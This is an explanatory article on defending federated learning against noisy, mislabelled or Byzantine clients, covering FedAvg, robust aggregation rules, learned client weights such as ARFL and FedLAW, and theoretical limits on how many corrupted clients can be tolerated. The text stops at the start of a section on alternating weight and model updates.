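# Learning client weights to protect federated learning from noisy, mislabelled or corrupted data

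## How federated averaging works and how corrupted clients damage it

Federated learning trains one model on data that many separate parties hold, without moving the data. Each party, or client, may be a phone, a hospital or a company. A client trains on its own samples and sends only its local update to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach and introduced its standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One of their examples was a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, where the training data would be everything a person types, including passwords.

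Keeping the data private also hides its faults. The server can't check whether a client's labels are wrong, because it receives only the model parameters the client got by training on them.

### One round of training

A model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, written together as θ. Its loss on a sample (an input with its correct label) measures how far the prediction is from the label. L_i(θ) is the average loss over the m_i samples of client i. The gradient of L_i lists the slope of that loss for every parameter and points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent repeats such steps, each time using the gradient on a small random batch of samples.

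A round of FedAvg goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current θ.
2. Each of them starts from θ and makes one or more passes of stochastic gradient descent over its own data.
3. Client i sends back the parameters it arrived at, θ_i.
4. The server takes the weighted average of what it receives:

θ_new = Σ_i α_i θ_i, with α_i = m_i / M

Here M is the total number of samples, and α_i is the weight of client i. When only some clients take part, the server rescales their weights to sum to one. A client with 600 of 1,000 samples has weight 0.6 in every round, regardless of what those samples contain.

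The weights m_i/M make every sample count equally, whichever client holds it, because the sum Σ_i (m_i/M) L_i(θ) is the average loss over all M samples. If each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the resulting models with these weights gives the same θ as one gradient step on the pooled data.

With many local steps, that equivalence no longer holds, and it is not obvious that averaging two neural networks gives a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss over the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg starts its clients from the same weights in every round.

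### Clean data that differ from client to client

Each L_i would be a fair estimate of the overall loss if samples were assigned to clients at random, but real data are not distributed that way. A phone holds one person's messages, and a hospital treats the patients who live nearby. When data are heterogeneous (or non-i.i.d.) like this, a single client's loss can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the overall loss. Theorists usually measure heterogeneity through gradients. For instance, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest distance between one clean client's gradient and the average over all clean clients.

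McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg copes with heterogeneous data, but they excluded clients that send corrupted updates from the scope of their work. The two problems are hard to separate because a hospital with unusual patients and a hospital with wrong labels both send updates that differ from the rest. A defence that rejects updates for being different will reject both.

### The kinds of corruption

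Clients can be corrupted without an attacker. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes non-malicious failures as generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. One of its examples is a bug in the code that turns raw user data into training samples. If the data were in a data centre, an engineer would often find such a bug by looking at it.

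Researchers mostly imitate these faults by spoiling clean datasets, and the recipes differ more than their names suggest. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, the paper that introduced the weighting method ARFL, use three of them:

- Label shuffling permutes a client's labels at random among its samples, so that they carry no information about the inputs.
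- Label flipping, in their version, gives all of a client's samples the same randomly chosen label.
- Noisy inputs leave the labels alone and add Gaussian noise to every pixel, or scramble half the characters when the data are text.

Peng and colleagues also use the term label flipping, but on ten classes numbered 0 to 9 they change label b to 9 − b, or to the class with the lowest probability under the current model. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), on the diagnosis of eye disease, uses a milder corruption called symmetric noise, which moves a chosen fraction of a client's labels to other classes picked uniformly at random. With ten classes, the true label stays the most common one for its inputs until that fraction reaches 90%, so the model can still learn something from such a client, but not from one with shuffled labels.

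The damage also depends on how bad labels are distributed across clients. The benchmark in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) separates two cases: half the labels are noisy within every client, or half the clients are noisy. Client weights can help in the second case but can do little in the first, because a weight applies to a whole client and every client is about equally bad. The case where weights can help is also the more harmful one. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that when clients are heterogeneous, a given share of bad samples does more damage concentrated in a few clients than spread across all of them.

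Li and colleagues measured plain FedAvg's accuracy on clean test data with 30% and 50% of clients corrupted. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, evenly over 100 clients. In FEMNIST, each client is a person, and the model classifies the characters they write by hand. In Shakespeare, each client is a speaking role, and the model predicts the next character of text in that role's lines.

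| FedAvg accuracy (%) | Clean | Shuffling, 30% / 50% | Flipping to one class, 30% / 50% | Noisy inputs, 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.6 | 61.2 / 47.0 | 65.0 / 51.8 | 73.8 / 73.6 |
| FEMNIST | 82.1 | 61.9 / 39.7 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 79.9 / 78.3 |
| Shakespeare | 53.8 | 52.0 / 47.7 | 52.1 / 41.9 | 51.9 / 50.4 |

Wrong labels do most of the harm. Pixel noise did not measurably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when it affected half the clients, so a defence has no lost accuracy to recover there. On FEMNIST, with labels shuffled on 30% of clients, accuracy averaged 61.9% over five random seeds with a standard deviation of about 21 points, so some runs went well and others went very badly.

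### Three clients and a straight line

Li and colleagues use a small example to show how one corrupted client can distort the averaged model. Three clients train a logistic-regression classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. With clean data, FedAvg learns a boundary close to the true one. They then corrupt Client 1, either by adding random noise to its inputs or by setting all its labels to class 1. In both cases the learned boundary moves away from the true one, even though the other two clients still have clean data.

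In the label case, this follows from how logistic regression is fitted. The model outputs a probability p that a sample belongs to class 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to the model's constant term is p minus the label (1 or 0). At the minimum, the weighted average of these slopes is zero, so the weighted average of p equals the weighted share of samples labelled 1.

Suppose the three clients hold equally many samples, half from each class. With clean labels, the share of samples labelled class 1 is 1/2. If Client 1 labels all its samples as class 1, the share rises to 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3. The model then has to give class 1 an average probability of 2/3, although only half the inputs belong to that class, and it does so by moving the decision boundary into the region of class 0.

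If Client 1 has weight α_1 and the other two clients split the rest, the share is (1 + α_1)/2. It falls to 0.55 at α_1 = 0.1 and returns to 0.5 at α_1 = 0. Reducing Client 1's weight therefore repairs most of the damage, even if the weight never reaches zero.

### Honest training on bad data, and Byzantine clients

That reassuring result depends on Client 1 following the training procedure and sending the update that gradient descent produces from its bad data. A Byzantine client can send anything. In the usual model, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adopts, such clients may also know the whole system and collude.

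Against a Byzantine client, a small weight is no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in one line. Suppose client N wants the average to come out as some vector u. It sends

θ_N = (u − Σ_{i<N} α_i θ_i) / α_N

and the weighted average is exactly u. Cutting α_N from 0.1 to 0.01 only means that the client has to send a longer vector. Among fixed weights, only zero stops it, and to set that zero the server must already know which client to exclude. (The proof takes the weights as settled before the updates arrive. A method that computes α_N from the update itself is harder to exploit, though not necessarily safe.)

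A client that trains honestly cannot send an arbitrary update. Peng and colleagues showed that for softmax regression, the many-class version of logistic regression, wrong labels can move a client's gradient only a bounded distance from the average of the clean clients' gradients, even if every label is wrong. The bound depends on the number of classes and the size of the inputs. The plain average can therefore beat defences built for the worst case. In their experiments, one client in ten had flipped labels. When each class's data were held by a single client, an extremely heterogeneous split, the plain average was more accurate than every robust rule they tried. But with softmax regression on data split randomly among clients, it was clearly the least accurate.

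Whether the guarantees also differ depends on which error is measured. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied how closely training can approach the best model for the honest clients. For a broad class of smooth losses, the lowest achievable error by this measure is of the same order whether the corrupted clients are Byzantine, which is the stronger threat, or merely have bad data.

Byzantine clients can harm a model's performance on unseen data more than clients with bad data can. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied stability, meaning how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest sample is replaced by another. A stable method does about as well on new data as on its training data. With f corrupted clients out of N, bad data add instability of order f/(N − f), which stays below one as long as the corrupted clients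 are a minority. Byzantine clients add instability of at least order √(f/(N − 2f)), which grows without limit as f nears half of N. They can do more damage because they can watch the traffic and change their behaviour when a single honest sample changes, while a client with bad data has a dataset that was fixed before training. The lower bound applies to convex losses, one particular robust rule and cases where at least a third of clients are Byzantine. Below a third, the size of the gap is still unknown.

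### Three ways to respond

The oldest response replaces the average with a fixed rule that outliers cannot drag far:

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the median of the clients' values.
- The trimmed mean drops a set fraction of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum keeps the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours.

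Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that score best by Krum's criterion. Practitioners tend to prefer it, although nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

A server can also try to detect corrupted clients and remove them, which amounts to setting their α_i to zero. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) object that the existing methods they know of then give all remaining clients equal weight. With heterogeneous data, those clients may hold far too many samples of some classes and hardly any of others.

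Their own method, FedLAW, belongs with ARFL to the third response: make the weights continuous and learn them together with the model. A client with somewhat unreliable labels can then keep some influence, and the weights of clean clients can shift to make up for what is missing. In general form the problem is

minimise Σ_i α_i L_i(θ) over both θ and α, with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i = 1

As it stands, this has a useless solution. For any fixed θ, the sum is linear in the weights, so the minimum puts all the weight on the client with the lowest loss. If three clients have losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.90, the best weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the second client is excluded over a difference of 0.01. The model then trains on the first client alone, which lowers that client's loss further and reinforces the weighting.

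Worse, the client that is easiest to fit may well be a corrupted one. If all of a client's labels have become class 1, a model that always predicts class 1 gets a loss near zero on that client's data.

The optimisation problem therefore needs a constraint or penalty that spreads the weight across clients. FedLAW caps each weight at a value t and limits how many weights may be non-zero. With t = 1/60, at least 60 clients must share the total weight. ARFL instead penalises departures from the FedAvg weights.

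How tight the cap or penalty should be depends on how many clients may be corrupted and in what way. The weights can be based on the losses that clients report, the distances between updates, losses and gradients together, or a few samples known to be clean. In each case, a client that knows the rule may find a way to keep its weight, and a plain median may do just as well.

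## Stating how many clients may be corrupted, and how

Any method that learns client weights relies on an assumption about the corruption, even if it is unstated. FedLAW bases its limits on the weights on the number of clients that may be corrupted. ARFL works only if corrupted clients have higher losses than clean ones, which depends on how their data was corrupted. Stating the number of corrupted clients is not enough, because seven out of ten can be fairly harmless, while three out of ten can make the problem unsolvable.

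### Five clients against five

Suppose ten clients hold equally many pictures of handwritten digits, and five of them have changed every label b to 9 − b. No label stays the same under this rule, so a model that matches all the labels in one group matches none in the other. The labels within each group are still consistent, and a model can learn either labelling equally well.

Now suppose the other five clients were the corrupted ones, and the labels that seemed wrong were right. The server would receive exactly the same updates and losses as before, so any procedure would produce the same model in both cases, and that model would be bad in at least one of them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The server can tell the two cases apart only with outside information, such as a few samples known to be clean.

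When six clients disagree with four, the server can follow the six, but this gives the right answer only if most clients are clean. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes a defence for compressed updates, also assumes a clean majority, because a malicious majority could define what normal behaviour looks like. Peng and colleagues formalise this limit. They call a rule robust if the distance between its output and the clean clients' average never exceeds a fixed multiple of those clients' spread, and they show that no such rule exists once half the clients are corrupted.

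An even split between clean and corrupted clients can also make a real method fail. Li and colleagues tested clustered federated learning, which sorts clients into two groups by the direction of their updates and treats one group as corrupted. On the FEMNIST handwriting dataset, it reached 81.2% accuracy with labels shuffled on 30% of clients. With labels shuffled on 50%, accuracy averaged 36.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points, which is about what two good runs and three failed ones would give. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's inability to identify which group was corrupted.

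### Corruption without a shared rule

Suppose instead that seven of the ten clients shuffle their labels separately. With ten balanced classes, a model can do no better on their data than to give every class a probability of 1/10, for an average loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A large network can lower the training loss by memorising one client's shuffled labels, but what it memorises doesn't help on another client's data. The three clean clients have consistent labels, and one model can fit all of them.

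The clean clients stand out even before anyone adjusts the weights. Suppose all ten clients hold the same mix of pictures, and a model trains on everything with equal weights. Without memorising, the best it can do is to output, for each picture, the share of each label that such pictures have in the pooled data. With seven clients shuffling, the true label has a share of 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.37 and every other label has 0.07. The loss is then −ln 0.37 = 0.99 on a clean client and 0.1 · 0.99 + 0.9 · 2.66 = 2.49 on a shuffled one. The same calculation for clients that share the rule b → 9 − b gives a less comfortable result:

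| Corrupted clients, of ten | Loss on a clean client | Loss on a corrupted client |
|---|---|---|
| 7, each shuffling separately | 0.99 | 2.49 |
| 4, sharing one rule | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 5, sharing one rule | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7, sharing one rule | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Li and colleagues state two assumptions for ARFL that correspond closely to this table. Corrupted clients' data must be independent, with no collusion, and a corrupted client must have a higher loss than a clean one under the model that best fits the pooled data. Seven clients that shuffle their labels separately meet the loss condition by a wide margin. If seven clients corrupt their labels by a shared rule, however, their losses are lower than those of the clean clients, so a method that trusts low losses would let them determine the model.

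The ARFL experiments, published in 2022 and run on small networks, show that the method can tolerate corruption in more than half of the clients when the corruption is independent. On CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, its accuracy changes little until more than 60% of clients are corrupted. It was 73.4% on clean data, 71.7% with 30% of clients corrupted and 69.7% with half. On FEMNIST, accuracy stays above 79% with 70% of clients corrupted, compared with 82.3% on clean data.

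The "flipping" runs in the same experiments don't test coordination either. Each corrupted client draws its single class independently, so with 50 corrupted clients and ten classes, only about five share any given class, while 50 clients are clean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARFL can't handle such high corruption rates when several clients shift their data towards the same distribution.

### Guarantees when clean clients are alike

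*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning is possible when fewer than half of the clients are corrupted, even by an adversary that knows all the data and the learning algorithm. The adversary can replace the datasets of f out of N clients, each holding m samples, with any data. The result depends on all clean clients drawing their samples from the same distribution. The class of models must also be simple enough that, with enough samples, average losses come close to expected losses for every model in the class at once.

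Their procedure compares every pair of datasets by finding the model whose average loss differs most between them. It keeps a client if that difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other clients, then trains on the data from all the clients it kept. Clean datasets resemble one another, so with high probability they all pass. A corrupted dataset may also pass, but since most clients are clean, it must then be close to at least one clean dataset and can't do much harm. The learner doesn't need to know f, and when all clients are clean, the procedure doesn't worsen the rate at which it learns. A federated server couldn't run this procedure as it stands, because it has no access to the datasets and searching over all models would take a great deal of computation. Konstantinov and colleagues study only what can be learned from the data, not how much computation it would take.

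Write s(n) for the largest gap, over all models in the class, between the average loss on n samples and the expected loss. The learned model's expected loss then exceeds the best possible by at most

2 s((N − f)m) + 6 (f/N) s(m)

The expression 2 s((N − f)m) is the error from having only a finite amount of clean data, and the rest is the price of the corruption. Take 100 clients with 400 samples each, and let s(n) be 1/√n, a typical rate if one ignores logarithms and constants. With 20 clients corrupted, the bound is 0.011 + 0.060 = 0.071. A client training alone on its 400 clean samples has a bound of 2/√400 = 0.10, so cooperation pays despite the corruption. With 30 corrupted clients the bound rises to 0.102, and the guarantee is no longer better than that for training alone. (The model itself may still be better, since these are upper bounds.)

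Recruiting more clients doesn't reduce the 0.060 due to corruption if a fifth of the new clients are corrupted too. Collecting 1,600 samples per client instead of 400 would halve it. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that some error from corruption is unavoidable, although their lower bound is far smaller. For two-class problems, an adversary can cause an error above f/(8Nm) with a probability of more than 1/20, regardless of the number of clients. That is only about 0.00006 in this example, which leaves a large gap between their guarantee and the lower bound.

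Merging all the data without keeping track of which client sent each sample is much worse. With 20% of clients corrupted, any learner that does this can have an error above 0.2/(8 · 0.8) ≈ 0.03, again with a probability of more than 1/20, however many samples it has. This is a good argument for weighting whole clients, because robust learning here depends on knowing which samples came from the same client.

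### A lower limit when clean clients differ

Clean clients in federated learning rarely share one distribution, and their differences bring the limit down. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. Let L_H be the average loss of the honest clients. For every θ, the average over honest clients of the squared distance between ∇L_i(θ) and ∇L_H(θ) must be at most

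G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

The honest clients' average gradient is zero at their best model, so G² limits their disagreement there. B limits how fast the disagreement grows as θ moves away from that model.

One example has two honest clients and a single parameter, θ. Client 1 has the loss θ²/2, and Client 2 has a constant loss because its data contain no information about the parameter. Their gradients are θ and 0, which average to θ/2. Each gradient is θ/2 from the average, so the mean squared distance is θ²/4, which equals the square of the average gradient. Here G = 0 and B = 1. Older theory allowed only for G, and no fixed G covers this case because the disagreement grows without limit as θ moves away from zero.

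For smooth, strongly convex losses with G > 0, Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can keep the error bounded unless

f/N < 1/(2 + B²)

This threshold is the breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted clients at which a method's error can no longer be bounded. It is one half for B = 0 and one third for B = 1. Below it, the guaranteed error can't be smaller than

(G²/8μ) · f / (N − (2 + B²) f)

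where μ is the least curvature of the honest clients' average loss. For ten clients, the factor that multiplies G²/8μ is:

| Corrupted clients | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no bound |
| 4 | 2.00 | no bound | no bound |

Heterogeneity hardly matters with one corrupted client, but it matters enormously with three.

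The proof adds undecided clients to the five-against-five argument. For example, among ten hospitals, three might record a diagnosis one way, three the opposite way, and four almost never see the disease. Either group of three could be the corrupted one, and the other four have too little relevant data to show which. In the proof, the undecided clients have nearly flat losses. A larger B allows flatter losses, and above the breakdown point they can be so flat that the two candidate models are arbitrarily far apart. The proof works even if the corrupted clients report their gradients correctly and only their training data is wrong.

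Allouah and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held images of a single digit. They added one to nine Byzantine clients that sent gradients with the sign reversed. Trimmed mean, median, Krum and the geometric median all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, even when each gradient was first averaged with its nearest neighbours. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but they couldn't determine B precisely for this task. The experiment therefore shows a limit well below one half but doesn't confirm the formula.

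Wrong labels do less damage when they shift a client's gradient by at most some distance A, as in softmax regression. Peng and colleagues proved that the plain average then has an error (measured as a squared gradient) of order (f/N)² A² for any share f/N of corrupted clients below one. On very heterogeneous data, their bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f/N)², which is 25 when 40% of clients are corrupted. For FABA, a rule that repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average, the bound grows without limit as the share approaches one third. But a model can be useless even when the plain average's bound holds. For example, if seven out of ten clients relabel each digit b as 9 − b, the plain average learns the wrong digits.

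### Methods that need the number, and the cost of a wrong one

The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and FedLAW require the user to specify how many clients may be corrupted. Krum also requires slightly more than an honest majority: 2f + 2 < N, where f is the number of corrupted clients and N is the total. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model, therefore tests at most eight malicious clients out of 20, although nine would still be a minority. The median and the procedure of Konstantinov and colleagues don't require a number and assume only that most clients are clean. ARFL doesn't require one either, but its spreading penalty λ has a similar role because it sets how far a client's loss may rise before its weight drops to zero. Li and colleagues used a λ 10,000 times larger on clean data than on corrupted data, so their experiments relied on knowing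 in advance whether any data was corrupted.

Underestimating the number of corrupted clients can ruin the aggregate. Suppose seven clean clients send the value 1 for some parameter and three corrupted clients send 100. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values returns 1. If it drops only two at each end, one corrupted value remains and the mean is 17.5. A Byzantine client could make that mean arbitrarily large.

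FedLAW limits how much weight corrupted clients can have when the server underestimates their number. Parsa and colleagues show that if the server expects f of N clients to be corrupted, allows N − f non-zero weights and caps each at 1/(N − f), then exactly N − f clients take part, all with equal weight. If the server expects two corrupted clients out of ten but there are four, eight clients take part. At least two of those eight are corrupted, and together the corrupted clients hold at least a quarter of the total weight. If the server expects four but there are two, it excludes at least two clean clients.

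How much harm it does to overestimate the number of corrupted clients depends on how much the clean clients differ. Allouah and colleagues rate an aggregation rule by a coefficient κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the clean clients' average is at most κ times the clean clients' mean squared spread. A rule that guards against f corrupted clients out of N can't have a κ below f/(N − 2f). For ten clients, this minimum is 0.125 when guarding against one and 2 when guarding against four, which is 16 times as large, even if only one client is actually corrupted. Their convergence proof also requires κB² < 1, so at B = 1 it doesn't cover a rule that guards against four. If the clean clients all send nearly the same update, the spread is small and overestimating does little harm.

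The accuracy lost on clean data also varies between studies. Li and colleagues found that Multi-Krum reached 67.0% on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 73.6% for FedAvg. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found a much smaller gap on the same dataset with 1,000 clients, 86.2% for Multi-Krum against 86.6% for FedAvg, and no loss for the trimmed mean. Against Byzantine clients it seems wise to overestimate the number of corrupted clients, since an underestimate can allow unlimited damage. The case for overestimating is weaker when the worry is mislabelled data, because a mislabelled client that gets past the defence can do only limited damage.

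When only some clients take part in each round, the number of corrupted clients among them varies. If 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and the server draws ten at random, it gets two corrupted ones on average, but five or more in about 2.5% of rounds. Over the 2,000 rounds that Li and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, that is about 50 rounds without a clean majority. A median over the round's updates gives no protection in those rounds. ARFL is less affected because it compares losses across all clients, using the last reported loss for those not in the current round.

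*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) considers the same random selection of clients from the attacker's side. To have a 99% probability of at least four malicious clients among the ten in a round, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 clients. Many experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round, which exaggerates what an attacker controlling the same share of all clients could achieve.

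### What share is realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on attacks has assumed far too many corrupted clients. The attacks they reviewed assume that up to 25% of clients are corrupted, and the defences up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million devices to reach 25%.

They therefore tested much smaller shares in simulations of systems with very many clients. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging with no defence. In the data attack, the compromised clients train on deliberately mislabelled samples, while in the model attack they send manipulated updates. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

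| Accuracy (%) of the plain average | No attack | Data attack, 0.1% of clients | Model attack, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain average is highly robust at practical shares of compromised clients. That conclusion is fair for mislabelled data but generous for the model attack, where one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points. With existing robust rules, even 1% of compromised clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Merely limiting how much data each client may contribute was also highly effective against mislabelled data.

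Later papers don't agree on what share of clients may be corrupted. *SLVR* (2025), which checks updates against the clients' own validation data, assumes a small share, such as 10%, and calls this standard in the literature. *OptiGradTrust* (2025), which scores how far to trust each update, describes up to 30% as realistic. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues that a small percentage is closer to practice, because breaking into many devices is expensive. These estimates rest on assumptions or arguments about cost rather than counts of corrupted clients in deployed systems.

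The argument from cost also applies only to attackers, because data can be corrupted by accident without anyone paying for it. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks unlikely to be a major risk when the clients are a few dozen banks or hospitals, since contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. But in a group of ten hospitals, a faulty export script at one hospital is enough to corrupt 10% of the clients.

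Accidental errors needn't be independent either. A bug in software that several clients use will spoil their labels in the same way, and the server cannot distinguish this from collusion. If three of the ten hospitals run the same faulty script and the other seven have very different patients, the corrupted share of 30% is above the breakdown point for B² = 2.

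## Setting the weights from the losses that clients report

A server can ask each client for a single number, the average loss of the current model on that client's training samples, without seeing the data itself. This takes little computation, because the client only runs the model over its data once more and the server doesn't have to compare long parameter vectors. Talukder and Islam chose losses for this reason in *Computationally Efficient Auto-Weighted Aggregation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, and they report that their rule needs as little as a tenth of the computation of existing rules.

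A client's loss is useful evidence of bad data because wrong labels usually contradict what the model has learned from other clients. ARFL, the method of Li and colleagues, turns these losses into weights. It relies on every client measuring and reporting its loss honestly.

### A bound on the loss of a mixture

Li and colleagues begin with a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training samples. Imagine drawing new samples from a mixture of all the clients' data distributions, in which client i has the share α_i. Write L_α(θ) for the model's expected loss on such a sample, and suppose that the loss on a single sample never exceeds a constant C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every model in the class satisfies

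L_α(θ) ≤ Σ_i α_i L_i(θ) + 2 Σ_i α_i R_i + 3C √(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ_i α_i²/m_i)

The sum Σ_i α_i L_i(θ) is the weighted training loss, which the clients can measure.

R_i is the Rademacher complexity of the model class on client i's data, which measures how well models in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the client's samples. A class that can match random signs can also fit training labels without learning anything that carries over to new data. Li and colleagues leave R_i out of their objective because they expect it to be of similar order for all clients, which train the same kind of model. The choice of weights would then hardly affect the sum. This argument is rough when clients differ in size, because R_i typically shrinks like 1/√m_i. A client with 10,000 samples would then have a tenth of the complexity term of a client with 100.

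The factor √(Σ_i α_i²/m_i) measures how much chance can distort the weighted loss. With five clients of 100 samples each, equal weights make it 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. Putting all the weight on one client raises it to 1/√100 = 0.10, as if the other 400 samples didn't exist. The reciprocal of Σ_i α_i²/m_i is therefore an effective number of samples, which reaches its maximum, M, only at the FedAvg weights m_i/M.

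The bound alone gives no protection against corruption, because L_α(θ) is the loss on the weighted mixture, which includes corrupted clients. If all the weight goes to a client that has labelled everything as class 1, the bound guarantees only that the model will do well on more data labelled the same way. Protection comes only from the added assumption that corrupted clients have higher losses than clean ones. The proof also assumes that the weights are fixed before the data is drawn, whereas ARFL chooses them after seeing the losses. The bound is therefore a good reason to try the objective that follows, but not a guarantee of the result.

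### The objective

ARFL keeps the weighted training loss and the chance term. It drops the square root and replaces the constants with a single adjustable number, the spreading penalty λ:

minimise Σ_i α_i L_i(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i α_i²/m_i over both θ and α, with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i = 1

A little algebra shows what the penalty does. Because the weights sum to one,

Σ_i α_i²/m_i = 1/M + Σ_i (α_i − m_i/M)²/m_i

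so the penalty is smallest at the FedAvg weights and grows with the squared distance from them. As λ grows without limit, ARFL becomes FedAvg. As λ approaches zero, the whole weight goes to the client with the lowest loss.

### Solving for the weights

When the model θ is held fixed, the losses are known numbers, and adding a little weight to client i changes the objective at the rate L_i + λα_i/m_i. At the best weights, all clients with positive weight must have the same rate, η. Otherwise, moving some weight from a client with a higher rate to one with a lower rate would reduce the objective. A client with zero weight has the rate L_i, which must be at least η, or moving some weight to that client would reduce the objective.

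These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for problems with inequality constraints. The objective is convex in the weights, so any weights that meet the conditions are the best ones. Solving L_i + λα_i/m_i = η gives

α_i = m_i (η − L_i)/λ if L_i < η, and α_i = 0 otherwise

so η is a cut-off loss. Its value follows from the requirement that the weights sum to one. Suppose the p clients with the lowest losses have positive weight. Let M_p be the number of samples they hold and L̄_p their average loss per sample. Then

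η = L̄_p + λ/M_p

and substituting this into the formula for α_i gives the closed form that Li and colleagues prove:

α_i = (m_i/M_p) [1 + M_p (L̄_p − L_i)/λ], cut off at zero

The factor m_i/M_p is the weight client i would have in FedAvg if only these p clients existed. The bracketed term raises this weight for clients with below-average losses and lowers it for the rest.

To find p, the server sorts the clients from lowest to highest loss and goes down the list. Client k belongs in the group if its loss is below the cut-off computed from the first k clients. Multiplying out that condition gives

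Σ_{i<k} m_i (L_k − L_i) < λ

The sum on the left never decreases down the list, so p is the position of the last client that passes. In this form, λ is the total amount by which a client's loss may exceed the losses of the clients ahead of it, with each gap counted once per sample.

### Five clients at three settings

Suppose five clients hold 100 samples each, and their losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 2.0. The last client has wrong labels. Its sum is 100 · (1.6 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 1.3) = 580, which exceeds λ = 500. The client with loss 0.7 has a sum of 60, so p = 4. The first four clients have an average loss of 0.55, so the cut-off is 0.55 + 500/400 = 1.80. The client with the lowest loss gets the weight 100 · (1.80 − 0.4)/500 = 0.28.

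| λ | Cut-off loss | Weights, from lowest to highest loss | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0, 0 | 242 |
| 500 | 1.80 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22, 0 | 397 |
| 5,000 | 10.84 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.18 | 498 |

With λ = 500, the weights are close to a plain average over the four clean clients. With λ = 5,000, the bad client has a weight of 0.18, only slightly less than its 0.20 in FedAvg. With λ = 50, the server also excludes the clean client with a loss of 0.7 and gives more than half the weight to a single client.

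Any λ above 60 and up to 580 gives positive weight to exactly the four clean clients, so λ needn't be set precisely in this example. The range narrows if the bad client's loss is closer to the others. If its loss were 0.9 instead of 2.0, its sum would be 140, and λ would have to lie between 60 and 140.

Other rules that use only the losses don't have a cut-off at zero. *FedNolowe*, for example, makes the weights a linear function of normalised losses. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) tested it with five clients, three of them unreliable. The two reliable clients got weights of 0.23 each and the unreliable ones got 0.18 or 0.19, so the unreliable clients, which should have had no weight, together got more than half the total.

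FedASL, a rule by Talukder and Islam, weights clients by how far their loss is from the median. Clients within a chosen number of standard deviations of the median all get equal weight, and those further away get a weight inversely proportional to their distance from it. In the five-client example, the median is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.59. If the cutoff is one standard deviation, and clients within it are weighted as if they were half a standard deviation from the median, the four clean clients get 0.24 each and the bad one gets 0.05.

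FedASL also lowers the weight of clients whose losses are unusually low, whereas ARFL gives such clients more weight. This can help against a corrupted client whose data is very easy to fit, such as one whose samples all carry the same label.

### From one round to the next

The closed form gives the best weights for a fixed model, and FedAvg-style training improves the model for fixed weights. ARFL alternates between the two:

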